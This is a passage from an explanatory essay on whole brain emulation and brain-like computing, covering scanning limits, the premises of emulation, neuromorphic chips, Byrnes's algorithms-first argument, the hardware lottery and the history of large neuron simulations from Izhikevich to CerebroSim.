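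Current recordings fall far short of capturing a whole human brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons, a physician who led the work on the 2025 report, estimates that following all 86 billion neurons at 200 samples a second would yield 17.2 trillion data points a second. The largest optical recordings follow about a million mouse neurons at about 20 samples a second, which yields 20 million data points a second, about 860,000 times fewer. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

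Mapping is slow, but it is less constrained because dead tissue doesn't move. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The experts at the Oxford workshop thought the images would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Electron microscopes show shapes well but reveal little about the molecules in a synapse, which affect how strongly it acts. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, and lets researchers label particular proteins.

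The computer that runs the finished model also has to supply it with a body. In Sandberg and Bostrom's description, the model's motor signals move a robot or a simulated body, whose senses send signals back. A model might run briefly without this, but people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within days. Copying the spinal cord along with the brain would add little to the computing load, since the cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, and it would preserve learned movement skills. A copy attached to a generic spinal cord might spend months of its own time learning to move, as patients in rehabilitation do.

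Sandberg and Bostrom thought that dedicated hardware might run the model more efficiently than general-purpose computers but would be expensive to develop unless it had other uses.

The need to combine data also affects whose abilities the copy would have. The roadmap distinguishes an *individual* emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills, from a *species-generic* one, which has the full human capacity to learn but need not resemble anyone in particular. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. Pooling might blur the learned connections that make an adult competent, so the first copy could not be expected to know chemistry, for example, and might have to study for years, as people do. A generic emulation would still count as general intelligence if it could learn, but copying would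 be less of the shortcut that made it attractive.

### Three premises

The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what a brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom base this on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer with enough time and memory can calculate anything a physical process calculates. Critics reply that brains are analogue, with voltages that vary continuously, whereas computers round every number. But brains are also noisy, which limits how much precision a computer needs. Firing neurons typically change the voltage in the surrounding tissue by millivolts, against background noise of tens of microvolts. If the whole range is a few millivolts, ten binary digits divide it into 1,024 steps, each smaller than the noise. Finer differences are unlikely to matter if the brain can't distinguish them from noise.

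Rounding errors could still grow until the copy and the original made different decisions. Sandberg and Bostrom accept this and ask only that the copy behave as the original might have, given the same noise. They also discount the suggestion that thought depends on quantum effects, citing estimates that quantum states in neurons break down about ten orders of magnitude too quickly to influence normal activity. These replies make computability the safest of the premises, although emulating a computable brain could still take an impractically large computer.

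The premise about detail is more doubtful. Copying every molecule is infeasible, so emulation needs a coarser level at which a model can ignore everything smaller and still behave correctly. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, because a programmer can predict what a program will do from its ones and zeros without following the electric currents, but turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. In some experiments, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision, which suggests that small events can matter in brains too. This is compatible with emulation at the level of neurons, but a manageable model would fail if single molecules often had similar effects.

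An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary level of detail somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell. Two participants thought that coarser models might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need the states or positions of protein complexes. Finer detail requires less understanding of what each part is for, but far more data and computing.

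Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed a long list of possible complications and judged most of them manageable. For example, if glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) process information in fine detail, a model would need at least ten times the storage, but computing needs would grow much less because glia change slowly. This kind of answer works well for any one complication but is weaker against many at once, because somebody has to measure each of them. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the necessary level of detail as an open question and want to settle it by testing models of small animals. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that if no suitable level exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

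Even if a manageable level of detail exists, researchers have to be able to measure it. Different settings of a model can produce the same recorded activity, so more recordings of the same kind may not identify the right settings. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) reports a workshop at which the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that inferring function from brain data is fundamentally hard, especially at large scale, and may require measuring molecules. He holds this view although he advises a company that hopes to emulate brains. Supporters reply that researchers can learn how structure predicts function in animals small enough to measure thoroughly, then apply the same relationship to larger brains. The plan is sensible but depends on the relationship holding in human brains, where researchers could not check it nearly as thoroughly.

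A scan of dead tissue would also miss whatever the brain was doing at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered after their brain activity had stopped. These cases are good evidence that a person's abilities survive in the brain's physical structure, but not that a microscope can read them there. The Carboncopies Foundation helps run a competition to test this, with a $100,000 prize for the first person to decode a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. At the end of 2025 the prize was unclaimed, and the organisers were still working out what should count as non-trivial.

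### From a human-level copy to superintelligence

An accurate copy of a person would at first be only as intelligent as that person. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons to think that copies could become superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than the best humans in nearly every field. Faster hardware could speed up their thinking, and their owners could duplicate them like any other file. Editing the copies is another possible route to superintelligence.

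Suppose a company has a copy of a good engineer and runs 1,000 duplicates of it at ten times human speed. Together they would do 10,000 person-years of thinking each year. The company could also train one copy and then duplicate it with its skills intact, whereas each new human expert takes decades to train.

The arithmetic assumes that the work can be split among the copies, but most projects have steps that depend on earlier ones. Suppose a project takes 10,000 person-years, and one percent of it, 100 person-years, must be done in sequence. That part takes ten years at ten times human speed, and extra copies don't shorten it. The thousand copies finish everything else in about a year, so the project takes around eleven years instead of one. Experiments also limit the speed, since cells in a laboratory don't grow faster when the scientist thinks faster. The copies also start with the same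 knowledge and the same blind spots. A thousand copies of one engineer might be less useful than copies of a hundred different specialists, though specialists have to spend time explaining things to each other.

The hardware may not exist either. Running a thousand copies at ten times human speed would take 10,000 times the computing power of one copy at normal speed, and in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons expects a single human-scale model to take up a large data centre. The guide describes the most ambitious attempt so far, in which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, or about 120 times longer than real time. The model was not an accurate copy of anyone's brain, and it would still have to run about 1,200 times faster to reach ten times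 human speed.

The Fudan machine spent much of its time moving data between processors, a problem that gets worse the faster an emulation runs. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a human brain along its fastest fibres. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the computers running one emulation must be within 300 kilometres of each other to keep delays no longer than the brain's. The limit falls to 30 kilometres at ten times human speed and to 300 metres at a thousand times.

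The speed and number of early emulations depend on which capability matures last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run more slowly than living brains, and little hardware would be left for duplicates. If it is scanning or modelling, powerful computers may already exist, and one successful emulation could be duplicated many times quite quickly.

Editing an emulation could in principle improve the quality of its thought as well as the amount. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation could use virtual brain–computer interfaces and simulated drugs. Its operators could also change the strength of some synapses, test the result and return to a saved version if the change did harm. But copying a brain is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, and improving the copy loses that advantage. Without a theory of what to change,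 editors would have to rely on trial and error among trillions of synapses. A very large and fast team of human-level copies could plausibly outperform any human organisation at work that is easy to divide among them. Creating individual minds far better than any human's is a much more speculative prospect.

### Who is trying to copy brains, and why

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly towards brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even when overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included. The Carboncopies Foundation, a Californian non-profit devoted to whole brain emulation, has nearly 100 team members in several countries. It is revising the 2008 roadmap and building artificial test brains whose wiring is known, so that researchers can check whether their methods reconstruct it correctly.

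Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly more modestly, as "very much a work-in-progress".

The field is so small that the same names recur. Eon Systems lists Sandberg as an adviser, and Philip Shiu, a co-author of the 2025 report, is also involved in the company. So most optimistic assessments of brain emulation come from people already committed to it, though some of them openly acknowledge its failures. The Carboncopies Foundation states that no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

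Many of these researchers have scientific motives that do not depend on emulating a human brain. An accurate model of a fly would let them repeat an experiment on the same brain as often as they liked and change one thing at a time. Schons also hopes to find efficient methods of computation that have already evolved.

Medical uses require models closer to human patients. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) suggests that researchers could use a digital brain to study Alzheimer's disease and addiction and to test new drugs. Schons compares this with aircraft design, where simulations have reduced the need for wind tunnels without replacing them. Neither studying disease nor testing drugs requires a copy of a particular person. The Carboncopies Foundation, which also discusses restorative uses, has to meet a stricter standard because it aims to reproduce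 an individual's cognition and behaviour.

People who want brain emulation for reasons related to AI have different goals. The Allen Institute hopes that brain models will help engineers build AI that learns from less data and uses less energy. Others want emulation as a protection against AI. Eon Systems' homepage, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, presents it as a way for people to thrive alongside much more intelligent machines. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion, considers copying researchers who work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and running the copies faster, in the hope that a copied human would be easier to trust than a language model. However, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* warns that a copy would tend to drift from the original person over time, so that trust might not last.

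This motive also depends on completing a whole emulation before AI developers exploit partial ones. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't reach a whole emulation without producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. The roadmap gives this objection some support, because Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules might help to create AI. Schons took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, hoping that systems modelled on human brains would share human values. He writes that he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, and that he gives more weight to the scientific and medical benefits.

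## The case that brain-like hardware is not the missing piece

Many engineers who build brain-like chips want cheaper computing and better instruments for neuroscience, and don't offer the chips as a route to general intelligence. Other researchers argue that general intelligence depends on learning algorithms, which ordinary chips can run. The engineers' modest aims leave open the possibility that their chips will turn out to matter a great deal for intelligence, but the algorithms-first view rules it out.

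### Cheaper computing and models of the brain

Oliver Rhodes, the Manchester engineer, told Scallan in October 2026 that researchers use neuromorphic systems for AI tasks and to simulate parts of the brain to understand it. He admires the brain mainly for its efficiency, since it combines sight, sound, touch and smell with very little delay, on the energy from about three meals a day. According to Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On neuromorphic computing* (2026), Mihai Petrovici's research group similarly aims to reproduce the dynamics of neurons efficiently and to find out how networks of spiking neurons compute.

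The fullest statement of this position is *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature* by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues. Its 23 authors include Christian Mayr and Hector Gonzalez, who developed SpiNNaker2, and staff of Intel, Sandia and Google DeepMind. The review describes neuromorphic computing as a way to run artificial neural networks efficiently, often where size, weight and power are limited, as in a drone or a smartwatch. It defines "scale" as the ability to work at the size, speed and energy that a real task demands. It says that comparing a machine's neuron count with an animal brain's is intuitive but undervalues what is distinctive about these machines.

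Kudithipudi and colleagues base their neuroscience rationale on how little of a brain conventional computers have simulated in detail. One well-known simulation of just over 31,000 neurons in the barrel cortex, the region that processes signals from a rodent's whiskers, required what was then the world's hundredth-largest supercomputer. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. The researchers hope that neuromorphic machines could run brain-sized models in real time, perhaps to help detect Alzheimer's disease in individual patients. A model built for neuroscience succeeds if it explains a circuit or a disease, whether or not it can do anything intelligent.

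Intel says Hala Point is not meant for neuroscience modelling, although Kudithipudi and colleagues think its Loihi 2 chips could simulate neurons at several levels of detail. Intel calls the machine a research prototype, and Sandia's researchers plan to use it for problems in device physics and computer architecture.

These engineers do make some wider claims about AI. Intel expects its research to lead to language models that learn continuously from new data, so that developers no longer have to retrain them on ever larger datasets. It presents this mainly as a way to save electricity, but continuous learning would also give the models a new ability. Rhodes says brains can still do things that AI cannot, and that his field looks to brains for solutions. Kudithipudi and colleagues expect the effects of large neuromorphic systems to be "profound at a level not unlike the revolution in AI".

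Kudithipudi and colleagues also hope for an "AlexNet moment", named after the image-recognition network that convinced many researchers in 2012 that deep learning worked. AlexNet ran on only two graphics processors, and they think a neuromorphic breakthrough might likewise start on a small machine and inspire larger ones. This view fits poorly with the expectation that a billion-neuron machine will become intelligent because of its size.

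Kudithipudi and colleagues also acknowledge that brain-like features are not "a magical solution". They accept that engineers could achieve the same optimisations without imitating biology, but believe that studying what evolution has already produced will be quicker. On this account, the value of brain-like hardware depends on how much time it saves.

### Byrnes's argument from learning principles

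Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher trained in physics, thinks engineers can use the brain's high-level algorithms without copying its machinery. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he expects researchers to build AGI by copying or reinventing those algorithms. He sees "no sign that neuromorphic hardware will be relevant for AGI".

Byrnes begins by conceding that brains may be almost impossible to understand in detail. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to configure a circuit of 37 logic gates on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. It used some transistors as something other than on-off switches, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Evolution built brains in a similar way, by keeping whatever worked, so Byrnes expects neurons to have dozens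 of odd side effects that some brain circuit relies on.

Byrnes's biological example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that generates rhythms in the stomachs of lobsters and other crustaceans. Researchers have mapped its complete wiring and studied it for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. (He takes this from a popular book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and says he has not checked its references.) Yet the cluster's function, producing a regular rhythm, is easy to describe, and a programmer can produce such a rhythm with a single line of code.

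Byrnes generalizes from such cases that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same thing. The circuit's mechanism may be hopelessly tangled, but the useful part of how it maps inputs to outputs can't be, because animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings.

Byrnes is most confident about the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for learning patterns, predicting events and choosing rewarding actions. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026) proposes that over 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. If so, an engineer needs the learning procedure but not the knowledge that any particular brain has acquired with it. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*,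 Byrnes compares this to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Engineers routinely train such networks without being able to explain what each connection in the finished network contributes.

Byrnes accepts the odd consequence that human intelligence should be easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. Researchers can say roughly what they want from human intelligence, such as conversation and invention. A worm's neurons may be adapted to an event that happens once in five generations, and an observer would have no way to know.

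Byrnes also argues that copying the machinery is wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it would take vastly longer if it did so by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. In December 2025 he added another example to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The Super Nintendo console generally ran at 3 megahertz, but a programmer who tried to write a perfectly faithful software emulator struggled to run it in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Less exact emulators had played the same games well enough on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s. Supporters of whole brain emulation can cite console emulators as proof that copying works without understanding, but these emulators also show how much computing power an exact copy can require.

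Spikes may even be a handicap. Byrnes suggests that because evolution had only neurons to work with, it might have had to use them to run an algorithm they are poorly suited to. This possibility would be hard to test before anyone knows the algorithm.

The argument is weakest when it moves from lobster stomachs to the cortex. The rhythm takes one line of code because people already know what the circuit is for. "Learns patterns and predicts events" describes what the cortex does, but nobody can yet write a program that does it as well. Byrnes says in the discussion below his essay that, besides a learning procedure, the cortex needs suitable starting connections between its regions and signals from older parts of the brain that, for example, mark human speech as worth attention. He calls his confidence that researchers are already close to understanding the cortex's algorithms a "not-terribly-justified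 gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists disagree. His brief dismissal of neuromorphic hardware rests partly on his impression that most people in the field make low-power sensors, which is a poor description of Hala Point or SpiNNaker2.

There is better evidence that the missing piece is knowledge of how learning works. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, surveys attempts to bring the brain's ways of learning into AI and finds that the exact rule by which synapses change is still unknown. The best method for training artificial networks is still backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Brains probably don't do this, because backpropagation sends the error back through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forward, whereas synapses generally work in one direction.

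Researchers have found more lifelike substitutes for backpropagation. A method called feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random connections, and the network still learns because its forward connections adjust until the random feedback becomes useful. Another method copies only the sign of each forward connection, and in some cases it comes close to backpropagation on a demanding image-recognition test. Both methods change the calculation, so neither requires a neuromorphic chip. Etter thinks that failures to transfer features of the brain into AI often reflect how little people understand about the brain's computations. This supports Byrnes's view of what is missing but doesn't support his optimism about finding it soon.

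People can hold the algorithms-first view and still be dissatisfied with current AI. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes works through a version in which human intelligence has a "secret sauce", an undiscovered learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks. He adds that he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions. Somebody who thinks large language models are already most of the way to AGI would reject them but agree with Byrnes that progress depends on algorithms that ordinary chips can run.

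### What a different chip cannot change

Computer science offers something close to a proof of part of this view. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it. It follows that any general-purpose digital chip can run whatever another digital chip can run, including a neuromorphic one, if it has enough time and memory. Updating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, for example, takes a multiplication, an addition and a comparison, which any phone can do.

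Special hardware changes the speed and cost of a computation, but not whether the computation is possible. In a large-scale 2012 simulation, IBM ran its planned neuromorphic architecture on a conventional supercomputer, though about 1,500 times slower than real time. If some program made Hala Point generally intelligent, the same program would make a large enough ordinary computer generally intelligent too, although it would run more slowly and the electricity bill might be enormous.

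A machine can still fail at a task because it is too slow. Tsinghua University's riderless bicycle, for example, would fall over if its controller ran 1,500 times too slowly. A slow program could learn to ride a simulated bicycle, because the simulation can be paused while the program computes. The argument also applies to analogue chips. Noise limits their precision, as it limits the brain's, so a digital model only has to be more precise than the noise.

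Kirkpatrick (2025) argues that an account based only on computability neglects some activities of mathematicians, who prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and some functions of neurons, which are more complex than transistors. The complexity of neurons seems to require a larger computation rather than an impossible one. If he is right about mathematicians, that would be a serious problem for AGI on any digital computer, including the brain-like machines Hala Point, Darwin Monkey and SpiNNaker2.

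Two machines that can compute the same things may still differ greatly in usefulness. An ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can, given enough time, but investors have spent billions of dollars on quantum machines, partly because Shor's algorithm would let such machines factor large numbers in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Kudithipudi and colleagues admit that neuromorphic computing has no comparable formal advantage, and they think this has almost certainly reduced investment. They also think people undervalue the human brain as an existence proof. The brain does show that intelligence can run on very little power, but a silicon chip that resembles a brain in only a few respects may not achieve the same.

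### The hardware lottery

A defender of neuromorphic chips can reply that nobody has unlimited time and memory. Researchers improve an algorithm by running it, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. If each attempt takes a year, they will probably work on something else.

Byrnes addresses cost, but only for the finished machine. He estimates that a computer could be about 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. This is roughly right, since a brain uses about 20 watts and the computer would therefore draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. But researchers would first have to find the algorithm. If each experiment meant giving such a machine twenty years of experience, as a human engineer needs, the electricity alone would cost about $3.5 million per attempt. A large AI company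 could afford many attempts, but most university laboratories could not afford even one, so cheaper hardware would let more people join the search.

Ordinary chips may also be worse at some algorithms than their advertised speed suggests. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objects that graphics processors reach their top speed only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. The commenter estimates that a graphics processor would need about a thousand times as many operations to run a brain model as a count of synaptic events implies. That number is rough and depends on how well a programmer can avoid multiplying by zero, but even a much smaller penalty would discourage researchers from trying such models.

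Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, called this problem the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her examples from the history of computing show that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. Deep learning benefited from one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) recounts that it took off when it began running on graphics processors, with AlexNet as the tipping point. Chip designers have since tuned their products to deep learning. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by specialists in chip design, describes modern chips as exceptionally good at the matrix multiplication that deep networks depend on.

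Spiking networks fit the hardware lottery argument well because their sparse activity is poorly suited to graphics processors. Kudithipudi and colleagues therefore use the argument to make a case for large neuromorphic systems, which they hope will lead to new brain-inspired methods in machine learning.

The hardware lottery is a good reason to discount the past failures of spiking networks, but it does not by itself make them more likely to be the better route to general intelligence. Suppose a researcher starts by giving them a 10 percent chance of being the better route. Suppose also that graphics processors suit them so badly that even a superior spiking method would have had a 95 percent chance of looking like a failure by now, while an inferior one would certainly have looked like one. After seeing only failures, the researcher should lower the estimate to about 9.5 percent. If fairer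 hardware had reduced the superior method's chance of looking like a failure to 50 percent, the same failures should lower the estimate to about 5 percent. The estimate does not rise above 10 percent in either case, so any confidence beyond that has to come from other evidence, such as the brain's own example.

The same excuse applies to other neglected ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* mentions text diffusion, which is unrelated to spikes. It refines a whole passage together instead of writing one word after another, and it might prove better than current language models if it had efficient hardware.

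Deep learning showed some promise even before it had suitable hardware. Kudithipudi and colleagues note that the type of network behind AlexNet had matured earlier on a small but useful task, recognizing handwritten digits. One might expect a good brain-like learning rule to show similar promise on small problems, even on unsuitable chips. But Kudithipudi and colleagues still list lifelong learning, the ability they most often associate with brains, among their open questions.

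Neuromorphic chips could also create a hardware lottery. Hooker warned that specialised hardware makes it harder to pursue unconventional ideas, and many neuromorphic chips are more specialised than a graphics processor. Rhodes's research includes designing algorithms to fit the chips' memory layout. If the brain's learning rule needs something the chips lack, years of such work might lead researchers away from that rule.

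Specialists disagree about which features of the brain to build into hardware. Kudithipudi and colleagues ask whether neurons and synapses are the right level to imitate. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) ask whether all-or-nothing spikes still make sense, and suggest packets that carry several bits each. They also note that neuromorphic chips mostly rely on a fast type of on-chip memory that costs over twenty times as much per bit as the standard kind. The expense has limited these chips to small recognition tasks. The cheaper memory works badly with the unpredictable access that spikes cause, so the researchers think updating one layer at a time may remain the best compromise. SpiNNaker2's programmable cores reduce the risk of choosing the wrong features to imitate.

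Software is part of the lottery too, and a new chip doesn't fix software problems. Kudithipudi and colleagues point to a shortage of shared benchmarks as well as the lack of compatible programming tools. A researcher with a promising learning rule may find it easier to test on a slow but familiar graphics processor than on a fast neuromorphic chip.

Researchers can influence what hardware gets built, though. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for expected hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. For brain-like computing, this would mean showing on existing machines that a learning rule is useful, then asking for a chip that runs it efficiently.

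### Where engineers and algorithm researchers disagree

Rhodes and Byrnes both think AI researchers can learn from the brain, and neither relies on neuron counts. They disagree about whether the brain's algorithm can be separated from its hardware. Rhodes stresses that the two evolved together over millions of years and suit each other, so an engineer who copies only the algorithm may lose what made it efficient. Byrnes replies, in effect, that a programmer can translate the algorithm for a different machine, and that silicon may even suit it better. He thinks the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, is largely a workaround for how slowly neurons transmit signals, so a computer with fast wires would have little use for a copy of it.

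Fellous and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that intelligence can run on many kinds of material, but that nobody can choose the best hardware for a task without clearly understanding the algorithm. That is a reason to look for the algorithm first, and to expect special hardware to be valuable once someone has found the algorithm.

The two camps also disagree about how much efficiency matters. Byrnes argues that a machine that uses thousands of times more energy than a brain would still transform the economy if it could do any job that people do remotely. Intel calls the cost of current AI models unsustainable. Efficiency also matters for robots and drones, which can't carry a 200-kilowatt power supply however valuable their work is.

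Byrnes acknowledges that his estimate of AGI's computing needs could be badly wrong. The first reason he lists is that researchers may miss a principle of the brain that isn't strictly necessary for intelligence but reduces the computing power it needs many times over, and they may compensate with brute force. People who build and test brain-like machines might be well placed to find such a principle. Ordinary chips could still run it, but if it were found on neuromorphic hardware after years in which nobody using graphics processors had thought it worth trying, Byrnes would have been wrong to call the hardware irrelevant.

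## Whether ability grows with the number of neurons

Arguments that brain-scale hardware is a step towards AGI often rely on neuron counts. Evidence to test these arguments has existed since 2005, when a researcher first simulated about as many neurons as a human brain contains.

The idea that more neurons bring more ability comes from comparing animals. Richard Granger, who studies brain circuits at Dartmouth College, said in IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) that large-brained mammals can do far more than small-brained ones and that "there evidently are not severely diminishing returns". Some neuron counts fit this pattern. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, a rhesus macaque about 6.4 billion and a human 86 billion. But an African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person. Nearly all are in its cerebellum, and its cerebral cortex has about a third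 as many neurons as a human's.

Even among animals, the location of the neurons matters. Comparisons between animals also hold much constant, because mammalian brains develop according to a similar plan and every animal spends its life learning. A computer with more simulated neurons has no such plan or lifetime of learning unless somebody supplies them.

### A human-sized network in 2005

Eugene Izhikevich, then at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, simulated 100 billion neurons with a quadrillion synapses. According to a description on acamedia.info, the underlying model had the six layers of a mammal's cortex and 24 types of neuron, each divided into compartments. The human-sized version kept this anatomy but left out plasticity.

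A cluster of 27 processors took 50 days to simulate one second of activity, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Izhikevich had no computer that could store a quadrillion synapses, so his program recomputed the connections from a rule at every step. The network had no task, but the run was useful as a benchmark for how much computing a model of this size needs.

Izhikevich estimated that nobody would simulate a brain in real time before 2016, and a project set out to prove him wrong using volunteers' home computers. The project aimed to reach AGI and claimed over 700 billion simulated neurons by April 2009. It had not produced AGI when its website disappeared after November 2010.

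### IBM's cat and Henry Markram's letter

In November 2009 IBM announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex. Modha (2009) reports in *Archives for 2009* that the largest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, and ran at best 83 times slower than real time. His group had reached 40 percent of the scale of a mouse's cortex in 2006 and the scale of a rat's in 2007, using a computer with more memory for each larger simulation.

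The cat-scale network had synapses that could learn, and much of its wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex. When the researchers stimulated it, activity spread between groups of neurons in much the same pattern as in living brains. In one demonstration the stimulus was the IBM logo, but Modha warned that the network was not learning it. He also wrote that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat", and explained that neuroscientists could not yet say how to wire a thinking system.

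These caveats did not satisfy Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Lausanne. Five days after the announcement, he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to reporters. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, quotes him as calling the network "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's. In IT World Canada's *I can haz cheezburger now?*, he objected that IBM had used point neurons with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivial synapses. He added that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points. In Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation* (2009), he said his own group could do it at once, but it would be a waste of time.

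IBM does not appear to have answered the letter formally. The closest thing to a reply is a correction reported by IEEE Spectrum. Modha told every journalist who interviewed him that it was a cat-*scale* simulation, not a cat brain. The magazine also defended the work as computer science, since spreading such a network evenly over 147,000 processors is difficult. The paper had won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, so the judges did not need to consider whether the network could perform any task.

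Markram was right that the number of interacting points is a poor measure of a brain. His own simulation had the more realistic neurons he thought were the remedy, but it was no more capable. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* observed that both groups' simulations resembled sleep rhythms or epilepsy far more than a cat's behaviour. Both lacked senses, muscles and essential structures such as the cerebellum and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

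### Larger and more realistic networks

IBM's 2012 run of 530 billion neurons was the largest brain-like network of its day, more than 300 times the size of the cat-scale network. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports that each experiment lasted 500 steps of one millisecond, or half a second of simulated time. Even an animal could not show much intelligence in half a second. IBM also used the same simulator to demonstrate practical applications, such as working out how things move across an image, but it configured those networks for particular jobs.

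A year later, researchers from Japan and Germany simulated 1.73 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, which took 40 minutes to simulate each second of activity. Gizmodo noted that they had connected the synapses at random, which is adequate to test how large a network a computer can run.

More recent models have better anatomy. In 2025 a team from Japan and the United States simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer, using 9 million neurons with branches and ion channels. This largely answered Markram's complaint about point neurons. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre. The model has a natural density of neurons and synapses, but it doesn't see anything. Its activity resembles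 that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

In the newest human-scale run, from September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (*CerebroSim*, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulated wiring comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the brain, including a type that traces bundles of nerve fibres. These scans divide the brain into small blocks, each with thousands of neurons or more. They indicate roughly how strongly regions connect but don't show individual synapses, so the program has to generate those.

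| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Times slower than real time | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | 4.3 million | Layered cortical anatomy, regenerated by rule |
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 83 at best | Statistics from cat cortex |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 | Map of macaque brain regions |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 | Random |
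| Fudan, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 120 | Human brain scans |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 | Mouse cell and connection databases |
| Macaque vision model, 2025 | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | about 15 | Macaque connection data |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | – | Human brain scans |

When the builders of these networks compared them with living brains, they compared patterns of activity, and none reported that a network had solved a problem. Usually they were testing the computer. In a weak-scaling test, for example, engineers enlarge the network and the machine together and measure how much efficiency they lose. Feng and colleagues kept 91 percent of their efficiency, which is impressive because spikes travel in tiny messages that supercomputer networks handle badly. Golosio and colleagues ran scaling tests on randomly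 wired networks and calculated that JUPITER, a new European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. These results show that computers can run ever larger networks, but not whether the networks become more capable as they grow.

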